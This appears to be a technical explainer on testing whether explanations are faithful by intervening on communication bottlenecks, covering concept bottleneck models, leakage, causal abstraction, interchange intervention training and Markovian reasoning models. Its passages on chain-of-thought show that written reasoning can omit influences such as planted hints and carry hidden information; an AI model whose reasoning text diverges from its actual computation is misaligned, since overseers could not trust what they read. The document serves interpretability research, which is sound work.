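# Testing whether an explanation is faithful by intervening on a communication bottleneck

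## What a communication bottleneck is and how it is tested

A communication bottleneck is a stage in an AI system that information must pass through in a form people can read, such as a list of named features or a passage of text. Designers usually add one to help explain the system's output. If everything that determines the output passes through this stage, people can read its contents to learn what the output depends on. Researchers commonly test whether a system works this way by changing the contents and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

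### A bird classifier with a readable middle

The standard example is the bird classifier in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The classifier has two stages, whereas an ordinary image classifier predicts the species directly from pixels. The first stage, a network g, scores the photograph x on 112 yes-or-no attributes, or "concepts", such as wing colours and beak shapes. The second, a much simpler network f, receives only these scores, ĉ = g(x), and predicts a species, ŷ = f(ĉ). The photograph can therefore affect the predicted species only through ĉ. Since f is a single linear layer in this model, each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept scores.

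The 112 scores are the channel. The network that produces them is the sender, and the network that takes them as input is the receiver. Together, the two networks make up the explained system, the model whose behaviour the explanation is about.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training such a model. The independent bottleneck trains the two stages separately on human annotations. The sender learns to predict attributes from photographs, and the receiver learns to predict species from the true attributes, although at run time it gets the sender's imperfect predictions instead. The sequential bottleneck trains the sender in the same way, then trains the receiver on the sender's predictions so that it can adapt to their errors. The joint bottleneck trains both at once and minimises the species loss plus λ times the concept loss. With λ near zero, training does not tie the middle layer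 to the concepts, and the model is an ordinary network. A very large λ approaches the sequential case. In between, the species loss also affects the sender, so training can shift the concept scores towards whatever helps to tell species apart.

| Training | What the receiver learns from | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | Predictions of a finished sender | 24.3% | 3.4% |
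| Joint | Predictions of a sender still in training | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% | – |

The design is attractive because a person can edit a concept at run time. If the model gives a high score for a brown wing when the wing is black, a birder can overwrite the score and have the receiver compute the species again. In the sequential and joint bird models, the receiver's inputs are raw scores with no fixed scale, so Koh and colleagues set an edited concept to the 95th percentile of its training values to mean "present" and to the 5th to mean "absent". They changed related concepts together, because a wing marked black should no longer be marked red, and they edited only parts visible in the photograph. Correcting several groups of concepts improved accuracy substantially, most of all in the independent model, whose receiver was trained on true concept values.

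They built the same kind of model to grade arthritis from knee x-rays by first predicting ten clinical concepts. Replacing two predicted concepts with a radiologist's values cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade. But one joint knee model with a low λ got slightly worse when given correct concept values. Its concept scores had drifted away from the concepts, so the correct values were the wrong input for its receiver.

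This kind of edit changes a variable in the model and has no bearing on causes in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of arthritis, which causes swelling. Raising the swelling score may correctly raise the predicted arthritis grade, even though swelling does not cause arthritis.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

How much such edits prove depends on what one wants from an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Their example is an imagined system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because the sensible-looking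 ones accompany correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached any answer. So neither users' approval nor their success at a task measures faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. Because they expect strict faithfulness to be nearly unattainable, they ask for measures of the degree of faithfulness.

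Their warning also applies to tests that rely on correct answers supplied by people, because those answers show what a model should do rather than what it does. In the bird experiments, a rise in accuracy after a correction means that the receiver is using the concepts roughly as a birder would. If a receiver had instead learned to treat red wings as evidence for a blue-winged species, corrections would not improve its accuracy, yet its concept scores might still be an exact account of how it reached its answers. The test of faithfulness is whether the output moved as the explanation predicted, even if it moved to a wrong answer.

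### Bypass and leakage

Someone reading the channel can miss information that goes around it or is hidden in it. A bypass is any route by which the input affects the output without passing through the channel. Designers sometimes add a bypass on purpose, called a side-channel, when the list of concepts is too short to determine the answer. Koh and colleagues considered this and noted that it prevents clean edits to a single concept, because the direct connection from input to output may carry information about the same concept.

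Leakage is information in the channel beyond what its labels or words convey to a reader. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every four and five from the data, leaving equal numbers of odd and even digits, and trained a sender to output two scores, "is a four" and "is a five". They then fixed the sender and trained a receiver to tell odd digits from even ones using those scores. Both concepts are false for every image, so the receiver should have done no better than chance, 50%, but it reached 69%. The scores vary with how much a digit looks like a four or a five, and these small differences carry information about where an image lies relative to the rest of the data. There was no bypass, and because the sender was trained first, its training did not reward it for passing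 extra information to the receiver.

Usage of the term "leakage" varies. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines task leakage using mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Under this definition, a concept leaks when its learned representation Ĉ reveals more about the label Y than the true concept C does, or I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). The paper also counts bypasses as leakage. For testing, it is better to distinguish the two because they need different remedies. Removing every connection outside the channel does not reduce leakage through the channel. Rounding the scores to yes or no removes some of that leakage but does not address a bypass.

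*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's accuracy comes from outside the visible concept scores and how much depends on their exact values. The study took trained bird models and fitted a new linear classifier to the visible scores alone, then another to the same scores rounded to yes or no. One was a concept embedding model, which shows the user one score per concept but gives its receiver a longer vector for each. With concept labels made separately for each photograph, this model identified the right species 67.5% of the time. The classifier fitted to its visible scores reached 52.2%, and the one fitted to the rounded scores reached 38.8%. The first drop, about 15 points, measures what the receiver got from outside the visible scores, and the second, about 13 points, measures what depended on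 their exact values. For a jointly trained concept bottleneck model, the drops were about 1 point and 5 points.

The 1-point drop cannot come from a real bypass, since that receiver reads only the scores. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that differences in training may account for part of it. The vectors are a bypass if the channel is the list of visible scores, but the same information is leakage if the channel is the vectors themselves, so researchers must decide which numbers count as the explanation before they claim either.

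### Where the channel sits

In the bird classifier, the channel is part of the system being explained and is the only route from input to output. No information can bypass it, so the only possible doubt is about what the scores carry.

Written reasoning is different because it is only one of several routes from the question to the answer. When a language model writes out its steps before answering, people read the text as an explanation, and the model also processes it on the way to its answer. But the question is still in the model's input, and activations computed directly from the question also feed the answer, so the answer may depend on the text only partly or not at all. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that a hint planted in the question can exert some of its influence through the written steps even when the steps never mention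 it. Because the text is not the only route, editing it may not change the answer. If an edit does change the answer, it is still unclear how much the text normally contributes.

A channel can also belong to a second model built to explain the first. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an explainer that compresses a language model's activations into a short list of concepts, which the paper calls a communication bottleneck, and answers questions about the model from that list. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an explainer that turns an activation into text and the text back into an activation. Editing the list or the text changes what the explainer outputs, but it doesn't affect the explained model unless someone feeds the result back into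 it. A successful edit is therefore direct evidence only about the explainer, and applying it to the explained model takes a further argument.

### Three kinds of intervention

Ablation removes or blanks the channel's contents, for instance by setting scores to zero or to their average, to test whether the output depends on them. A hand edit sets the contents to a value a person chooses, to test whether the receiver responds to that value.

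Removing the text and editing it can give very different results. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried both on the written reasoning of five small language models, each on four tasks with two possible answers. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers flipped in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they rewrote the reasoning to contain a mistake that implied the opposite answer, flips were more common, and on a task about spotting anachronisms they exceeded 50% for every model. That was also the task on which reasoning improved accuracy least. The models followed misleading reasoning even though they had not needed the reasoning to answer, so an experimenter who ran only the edit might well have concluded that reasoning normally produces the answers.

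An interchange intervention takes the new value from the system itself. The experimenter runs the system on one input, the source, records the value of some internal part, and substitutes that value when running the system on another input, the base. Suppose the base is a photograph of a male summer tanager, which is all red, and the source is a photograph of a crow. Copying only the wing-colour scores gives the receiver the scores for a red bird with black wings, so if the concepts work as their names suggest, the output should be a scarlet tanager. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the system gives the predicted output. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple description correctly summarises a complicated mechanism, bases its tests on these swaps.

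In a system without labelled scores, the experimenter must first say which part of the network holds the variable. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the general form as

ĥ = A⁻¹((I − D) A(h_base) + D A(h_source)).

Here h is the vector of activations at some layer, A re-expresses it in coordinates that separate the variables, I is the identity matrix, and D picks out the coordinates of the variable to swap. The formula takes those coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, then converts the result back to the original coordinates.

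Each piece of the mixture comes from a real run, which is an advantage over a hand edit, but the system may never produce that combination. In an example from Grant and colleagues, natural activations fill a disc of radius r. A swap that combines the horizontal coordinate of a point on the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a point at the top gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Such a state is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything that occurred in training. It can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that are inactive in normal operation, and these may produce the predicted output for a reason that never applies in practice.

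Redundancy can also make ablations and swaps give different results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that a network can have several carriers of the same information such that swapping any one of them flips the output but removing any one does not. This can happen with only two carriers. Suppose each contributes −½ to a total, and the output is "yes" when the total is above zero and "no" otherwise. Removing one carrier leaves −½, so the output stays "no". Replacing one with a value of +1 from another input gives +½, so the output flips to "yes". Both results are correct, because a carrier can control the output without being necessary for it.

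### Three separate questions

The word "faithful" therefore covers three questions, whose answers can differ for the same system: does the receiver use the channel, does anything else affect the output, and do the channel's contents mean what a reader takes them to mean? Intervening on the channel tests the first question most directly. It cannot by itself rule out another route to the output, because it leaves everything outside the channel unchanged. Unless the system's architecture settles whether such a route exists, testing for one requires changing the rest of the system while holding the channel fixed. In the digit experiment, the receiver uses only the channel, but the channel's contents still do not mean what a reader takes them to mean.

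*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept bottleneck before its output layer. Causal faithfulness requires that the named variables take part in the computation and that the explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing them, within a range that training prepared the model for. Semantic faithfulness requires that the names be accurate and that the named variables account for enough of the prediction. That last condition is more about what else affects the output than about what the names mean, and fits better under that question. The paper's example of leakage is a variable labeled "sports" that also encodes gender. The explanation can predict exactly what happens when someone turns the variable up or down, but a reader who trusts the label will still be wrong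 about why it happens.

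## The case for matching interventions with causal abstraction

Researchers need to work out what an explanation predicts before they can test whether an output changes as predicted. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and their colleagues propose that the explanation should be a small causal model, like a short program whose variables people can read and change. In their view, the explanation is faithful to a network to the degree that changing a variable in the small model has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

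A Stanford AI Lab blog post on this work notes that engineers know every weight and operation in a network, so in one sense they can explain all of its behaviour. But a list of operations does not help anyone judge whether the network treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. For that, people need a description they can understand that is also true of the underlying operations.

### The addition example

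The blog post describes a network that correctly adds three numbers and has one hidden layer of three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. Suppose someone proposes that it adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separately, and then combines the results. As a causal model, this explanation is

S1 = X1 + X2, w = X3, S2 = S1 + w.

The proposal also includes the claim that L3 holds S1. For the base input [1, 3, 5], the model gives S1 = 4, w = 5 and an output of 9. For the source input [4, 5, 6], it gives S1 = 9, w = 6 and an output of 15. Swapping the source's S1 into the base run gives an output of 9 + 5 = 14. The experimenter then makes the matching swap in the network, copying L3's activation on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5]. If the network outputs 14, that is evidence that L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers.

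If the other neurons supply the rest of the sum, rival claims about L3 predict different outputs. The source [2, 2, 7] is a useful check because its first two numbers also add up to 4, so copying L3 from it should change nothing.

| What L3 holds | Output after a swap from [4, 5, 6] | Output after a swap from [2, 2, 7] |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 14 | 9 |
| First number only | 12 | 10 |
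| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 10 |
| Sum of all three numbers | 15 | 11 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 9 | 9 |

These two swaps give the same results whether the network keeps the first number in L3 or the sum of the last two. A swap from [0, 0, 0] distinguishes the two cases because it gives 8 in one and 1 in the other. A handful of successful swaps therefore supports an explanation only over alternatives that would have given different results on those swaps.

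### The formal definition

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one mechanism per variable. The mechanism F_X is a function that computes the value of X from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces some of the mechanisms with constants, as when S1 became 9 regardless of X1 and X2. A neural network is also a causal model, with neurons as its variables and weighted sums and activation functions as its mechanisms. The theory therefore compares two causal models, the network N and the explanation H.

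An alignment map specifies which neurons correspond to which variables of H. It assigns each variable X a set of neurons, called a cell and written Π_X, and no neuron belongs to two cells. Neurons that correspond to nothing in H go into a leftover cell. The map also includes a function π_X for each variable, which translates the cell's activations into a value of X. In the adder, the cell for S1 contains L3 and the cell for w might contain L1. If L3's activation is twice the sum, π_S1 halves it.

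A cell can contain several neurons, and the translation can discard detail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that uses two neurons, max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), to represent whether two inputs are equal. If the inputs are equal, both neurons are zero, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The translation depends only on whether the two activations match, so it discards the size of the difference.

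Together, the functions π_X translate a whole state of the network into a state of H. Call this translation τ. They also translate an intervention i on the network's cells into an intervention ω(i) on H. The explanation H is a constructive abstraction of N under the alignment if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

τ(Solve(N_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)).

N_i is the network with the intervention in place, and Solve runs a model and returns the values of all its variables. The equation means that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then performing it on the explanation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable. The cells specify that part of the claim.

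The word "every" makes the definition demanding because it includes changes to several variables at once. For example, taking S1 from [4, 5, 6] and w from [2, 2, 7] should give 9 + 7 = 16. But the definition does not cover every activation an experimenter could write into the network. Geiger and colleagues build π from real runs. If [1, 3, 5] produces some activation in L3, that activation translates to 4, because S1 is 4 on the same input. If an input with a different value of S1 produced the same activation, no consistent translation would exist and the explanation would fail. An activation that no input produces has no translation, so the definition does not specify what effect it should have.

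In the bird classifier, the architecture supplies the cells, one score for each attribute, but the result of the test still depends on π. If π rounds each score to yes or no, two photographs can have the same attributes according to H and still get different species from the receiver, which violates the equation. The same classifier can pass if π keeps the exact scores. The definition therefore detects leakage only if the explanation's variables take the values that a reader would give them.

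### Measuring partial agreement

Complex networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, therefore use IIA to measure partial success:

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_{b,s} 1[IntInv(H, b, s, V) = κ(IntInv(N, b, s, Π_V))].

The sum runs over all pairs of a base b and a source s from n inputs. IntInv is the output for b after replacing the value of the variable V, or of its cell in the network, with its value from s. The function κ turns the network's output scores into a single answer, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually sample pairs because there are too many to try them all. If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is just how often the network's answers match the model's.

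Their smallest example shows that a network can answer every input correctly and still fail an intervention test. Two inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1, and the network should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its hidden units are h1 = 0.45x1 + 0.05x2 and h2 = 0.05x1 + 0.5x2, and it answers "true" when h1 + h2 exceeds 1, which gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. The proposed explanation is that h1 holds x1, h2 holds x2, and the output combines them. If we run the network on the base input (0, 1) but copy in h1 from the source input (1, 0), both variables are 1 under this explanation, so the answer should be "true". But the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and answers "false". Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 fail, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81.25%. They fail because each unit also depends slightly on the other input, and the total exceeds 1 only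 when both of these small contributions are present.

These six failures matter even though they all involve combinations of hidden-unit values that none of the four inputs produces. The explanation correctly predicts everything the network does in normal use, but it also makes a false claim about how the network does it, namely that each unit holds one input. Testing that claim requires combinations that never occur in normal use, because the values of both units then always come from the same one of the four inputs.

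### Why matching behaviour is not enough

The main argument for such a demanding criterion is that very different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained networks to classify images of three handwritten digits. The first digit selects one of the other two, and the network must decide whether the selected digit is 5 or more. For one group of networks, digits of 5 or more were always reddish in the training images and smaller ones greenish. These networks scored 100% on new images of the same kind, so an explanation based on the digits' shapes fitted their behaviour perfectly. But the networks had learned to use colour, which more images of the same kind could never have revealed. The explanation mispredicted the results of 32% of interventions, such as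 recolouring a digit.

Researchers often train a "probe", a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. A swap tests whether the output depends on that information.

If H matches the network under interventions, people can use this small model to work out what would have happened if things had been different. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider answering such questions part of explaining an outcome. The framework also covers ablations and hand edits.

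It is less clear which explanation the criterion should favour when a network makes mistakes. Suppose a network nearly follows a simple rule for judging whether two objects are the same but treats one unequal pair as equal. A more complicated model that includes this error matches the network exactly, so on a strict reading it is the better explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that people may still prefer the simple rule, and that it makes sense to say the network misrepresents the pair only by reference to that rule. An IIA below 100% can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong about the network or that the network sometimes departs from a rule that mostly describes it.

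### Flexible alignment maps

Researchers must first find the cells in a trained network, which usually spreads a variable across many neurons that also carry other things. Geiger's group studied a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. They could not find where the network held the intermediate answers until they rotated the activations into new coordinates, as A does in the earlier swap formula. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by adjusting it until swaps in the new coordinates give the outputs that H predicts.

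Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function instead of a rotation. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, at least for interchange interventions. The theorem has further conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Each layer preserves all the information about the input.
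- In each layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network's neurons can be divided up to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

The middle two conditions explain why the result holds. Because the activations still identify the input, the map can re-encode them as the algorithm's variables. After a swap, the inverse map has to turn the mixture back into ordinary activations, and it can be built so that these lead to the predicted answer. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm and uses the network only to produce the output.

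Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that could not do the task. With a reversible neural network as the map, they reached an IIA of over 80% on the paired-objects task using a network with random weights. They also used a language task in which one person in a sentence gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. IIA reached 100% for language models with random weights at every size tested, although the two smallest models never learned the task even after full training. With linear maps, IIA came close to 100% only for a fully trained model.

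An IIA above the network's own accuracy, as in these results, is a warning sign. Ordinary accuracy is the special case of IIA without a real swap, so if a network succeeds with swaps but fails without them, the map is probably responsible for the success. Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw this with linear maps too. The learned map also failed on test sentences containing names absent from its training, so good performance on familiar names did not show that it had found a general mechanism.

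Restricting the map to linear functions reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable in the explanation. In one case, a subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Yet simple rotations failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps, so always choosing the most restrictive map would not solve the problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps one allows, and suggest judging the choice of maps by how well the resulting explanations generalise and predict.

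### Training a network to follow the model

Designers who train the routing themselves can declare the alignment in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues do this in interchange intervention training (IIT). They choose a causal model H, assign its variables to parts of a network with weights θ, and train the network to minimise

L_IIT = Σ_{b,s} Loss(IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(N_θ, b, s, Π_V)).

In the addition example, a training step runs the network on [1, 3, 5] with L3 overwritten by its value on [4, 5, 6], then adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to 14. The gradient passes back through both runs, so the step also changes how the network computes L3 on the source input, [4, 5, 6]. IIT keeps the map fixed during this training. Distributed alignment search uses a loss of the same form but trains the map instead of the network.

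If the loss is zero on all pairs, H is an abstraction of the network, at least for swaps of the variable in the loss. The converse is false, because the outputs can all be right while the loss is still positive. For example, a single IIT step raised the small true-or-false network's IIA from 81.25% to 100% but left some loss.

A larger test used images of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid, where the top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer. The causal model identifies each digit separately, then uses the top-left one to select the answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues assigned each of the model's four digit variables to one quadrant of an early layer. The training images never had certain digits in certain positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, but the test images did. The full version of IIT also copied activations between positions, on the grounds that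 a 3 should have the same representation wherever it appears.

| Training method | Right answers, training images | Right answers, test images | IIA, training images | IIA, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.1% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Extra images made by swapping digits | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT, swaps within a position only | 99.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| IIT, swaps between positions as well | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |

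Adding images did nearly as well as full IIT, so much of the improvement may come from training on the missing combinations. But extra data did not match IIT on a second task, in which a language model judged how two sentences are logically related. Training on extra sentences produced perfect answers but a very low IIA, while IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%. Correct answers on a wide range of inputs therefore may not establish what internal structure a model has.

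### How training changes the criteria

Declaring the alignment in advance weakens the objection of Sutter and colleagues. Their theorem relies on choosing a map to suit a finished network. A map declared in advance can't be fitted to the network this way, so a high IIA has to come from the network itself.

Designers can regain some of that freedom by trying several alignments and reporting the best. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found in early experiments that each cell had to sit directly above its own part of the image, and that cells close to the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses IIT to predict blood sugar in people with diabetes, also notes that different alignments can give different results. A reader needs to know how many alignments the designers tried and whether they chose one before seeing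 the test scores.

Adding layers to a network can also make swaps succeed for an algorithm the original network didn't use. Suppose someone takes a network that solves a task one way, finds a flexible map that aligns it with a different algorithm, and inserts the map and its inverse as new layers. The new layers cancel out in normal use, so the outputs stay the same. But swaps made at the point between them now succeed under a declared alignment, because the algorithm's variables sit in actual neurons. The high score correctly measures how the enlarged network responds to swaps, but it isn't evidence of how the original reached its answers. So when designers add a channel to an existing model, the result applies to the combined system.

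Training also creates a new problem, because it may optimise the same score that is used to test the explanation. A high score can still be meaningful, since IIT can give a network the structure its designers wanted. But a score on the training swaps cannot show whether the network learned a general mechanism or memorised responses. In the table, IIT with swaps within a position reached 99.5% on training images, which alone would suggest an almost perfect explanation, but only 16.9% on test images.

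Held-out inputs are therefore essential, though they may be less new to the network than they seem. When IIT copied activations between positions, the network was trained with digits in positions where its training images never had them. The 94.9% on test images is good evidence that the network can handle those combinations of digit and position, but weaker evidence about combinations that neither the images nor the swaps included.

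A fair test also needs kinds of intervention not used in training. In the four-digit experiment, each swap changed one variable while the rest of the network kept its values from the base. The definition of abstraction covers simultaneous changes to several variables as well, with values from different sources. Geiger and colleagues also define recursive swaps, which copy a value from a run that already contains a swap. A network that succeeds on single swaps may still fail on either kind. Basic IIT never swaps the leftover neurons, but a stricter version does, to limit bypasses.

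Khanzadeh and colleagues show how much the kind of intervention can matter. In three of their networks, the unit that was supposed to represent the first digit matched the rest of the network's behavior on every observed image, but the network used a separate route to read that digit. Editing the image did not reveal this because it changed both routes together, whereas setting the unit directly revealed it because the output stayed the same.

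Their auditing method still usually missed the problem. It chose interventions for which the remaining candidate explanations made different predictions, but every candidate wrongly implied that the unit mattered. When the method could make larger changes, including setting the unit, 97% of its runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty more interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these false guarantees. An audit should therefore include some interventions chosen for reasons other than comparing the designers' hypotheses.

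### CAuSE: a text explainer trained with IIT

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to written explanations. Its explainer describes the decisions of classifiers that take both an image and text, for instance to judge whether a meme is offensive. The classifier's encoder turns the input into a vector c, and its final part, C1, turns c into a label. Both stay fixed. The explainer passes c to GPT-2, a small language model, which writes an explanation. An "aggregator" then converts GPT-2's output scores into a vector the same size as c, and C2, a network with the same structure as C1, predicts the label from that vector.

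The training loss is

L = L_text + L_TS + L_IIT + R_match.

L_text trains GPT-2 to imitate explanations written by people. L_TS trains C2 to give the same label probabilities as C1, and R_match brings their weights closer together. At each step, L_IIT swaps the activations of a random 20% of neurons in both C1 and C2 and penalises differences between the resulting probabilities. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that if C1 and C2 come to have identical weights and respond identically to swaps, the whole explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier. The proof uses a lemma that the text stage, from c through GPT-2 and the aggregator, returns c unchanged.

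This result is much weaker evidence about the text than it may appear. In the addition example, H was a simple model that people could read, but here C2 is as complex as the part of the classifier it copies. The swaps take place inside C1 and C2, after the text stage, so none of them replaces one explanation's words with another's. L_IIT can therefore be low even if the label does not depend on what the explanation says.

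Another difficulty is that the lemma's proof depends on GPT-2's scores carrying information beyond the words, which is leakage if the words are the explanation. The aggregator adds up these scores across all positions in the text, giving about 50,000 numbers, one for each item in GPT-2's vocabulary, and does not read the finished sentence. For the text stage to return c exactly, those numbers must preserve everything in c, which is far more than a short sentence tells a reader. L_text also rewards plausibility, because GPT-2 learns its wording from people who never saw inside the classifier.

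The experiments offer some independent support, because Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also measured faithfulness with a metric they did not include in the training loss. They adapted this metric, CCMR, from an earlier counterfactual test of written explanations. CAuSE scored higher on CCMR than other methods. In most cases, adding L_IIT and R_match to L_TS improved both CCMR and agreement with the classifier's labels. This suggests that the extra terms help, but it does not separate the effect of swaps from that of copying weights.

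A more direct test would copy the written explanation from one input into the run on another and check whether C2's label changed accordingly. But someone would first have to decide which label each text implies. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes, researchers typically need a complete high-level model first, because it supplies the correct output for each swap. They can write such a model for three numbers or a list of bird attributes, but with free text, a person or another language model has to read each explanation and judge what follows from it, so the test is only as reliable as that judgement.

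## The case for building the guarantee into the system

An audit can miss a route around the channel that nobody thought to test, as most of the audits by Khanzadeh and colleagues did. Some designers therefore prefer to build systems in which every path from the input to the output crosses the channel, so that nobody needs an experiment to rule out a bypass.

### A property of the computation graph

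A computation graph has one node for each value that a system computes, and an arrow from each value to every value that depends directly on it. The channel closes the graph if removing its nodes would leave no chain of arrows from the input X to the output Y. Let M be the channel's contents. Anything else the receiver uses, such as its fixed weights or a random number U, then has no connection to the input. So Y = f(M, U), and

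P(Y | M = m, X = x) = P(Y | M = m)

for every input x that can produce the contents m. In the bird classifier, two photographs with identical scores must get the same species. An experimenter could run a complement test, feeding in a different photograph while holding the scores fixed, but the graph already settles the result.

Experiments cover only the inputs and interventions that someone tried, whereas a guarantee built into the architecture also covers inputs that first appear after deployment. Experimenters often have to put a network into states that never arise in normal use, and checking the architecture avoids this. The guarantee also survives further training, which changes the weights but not the connections. If training rewards using a feature of the input that the channel doesn't show, a network with a route around the channel may learn to use that route. A network without such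 a route can only change what it puts in the channel.

The argument works in only one direction. An open route does not prove that information flows along it, because its weights may be zero.

The graph also has to be complete. Suppose a language model writes out its reasoning and a program then deletes the question. The model normally stores activations for the text it has processed, and those for the reasoning depend on the question. If the model reuses them when it answers, the question still affects the answer without passing through the words. To remove this path, the program must discard the stored activations and have the model reread the reasoning without the question. The nodes in the graph must also be the ones that people see, and people don't see a concept embedding model's vectors.

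### Markovian language models

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, built a closed graph for written reasoning. They call the model Markovian because, as in a Markov process, what comes next depends only on the current state, which here is the reasoning text. Most of their experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The same weights θ play both parts. As the sender, u_θ, the model turns a question q into a text T, and as the receiver, π_θ, it predicts the answer a from T alone. Each round of training has five steps:

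1. The model reads a question and writes several different texts about it. Each has a maximum length of 50 to 150 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.
2. The program removes the question and gives the model one text at a time.
3. For each text, the program records ln π_θ(a | T), the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer. It subtracts the same quantity for a frozen copy of the original model reading a text of its own. The difference is the reward R.
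4. The program compares the texts with one another by computing A = (R − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the batch.
5. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss L = −Ā ln u_θ(T | q) − A + β·KL.

In the loss, Ā has the same value as A, but training treats it as a constant. The first term makes the sender more likely to write texts that scored above average. The second improves the receiver's predictions from those texts, which is possible because the reward depends on θ. The third penalises the sender for writing differently from the original model, with β set to 0.1.

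As a control, Viteri and colleagues trained a second model in the same way but let it see the question when it answered. They then damaged both models' texts by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting text from the start or end. The last column of the table gives the Markovian model's average loss of accuracy minus the control's, in percentage points.

| Task | Before training | Markovian | Control | Extra loss from damage |
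|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 25.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 4.4 |
| SVAMP (simple maths problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 11.2 |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | −1.5 |

The large gains over the original model come mainly from training, since the control made similar gains. Compared with the control, closing the graph lowers scores by 3.6 points on average but by as much as 13 on MMLU, so whether the loss is acceptable depends on the task.

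Viteri and colleagues take the damage results as evidence that the Markovian model relies more heavily on its text. They found the same pattern when the models had to continue Wikipedia articles. The Markovian model lost more log-probability than the control, by 0.235 when they damaged 20% of the text and by 0.981 when they damaged all of it. But the Markovian model has no other source of information about the question, so it was bound to do worse once the text became unreadable. The comparison mostly measures how much the control can rely on the question instead.

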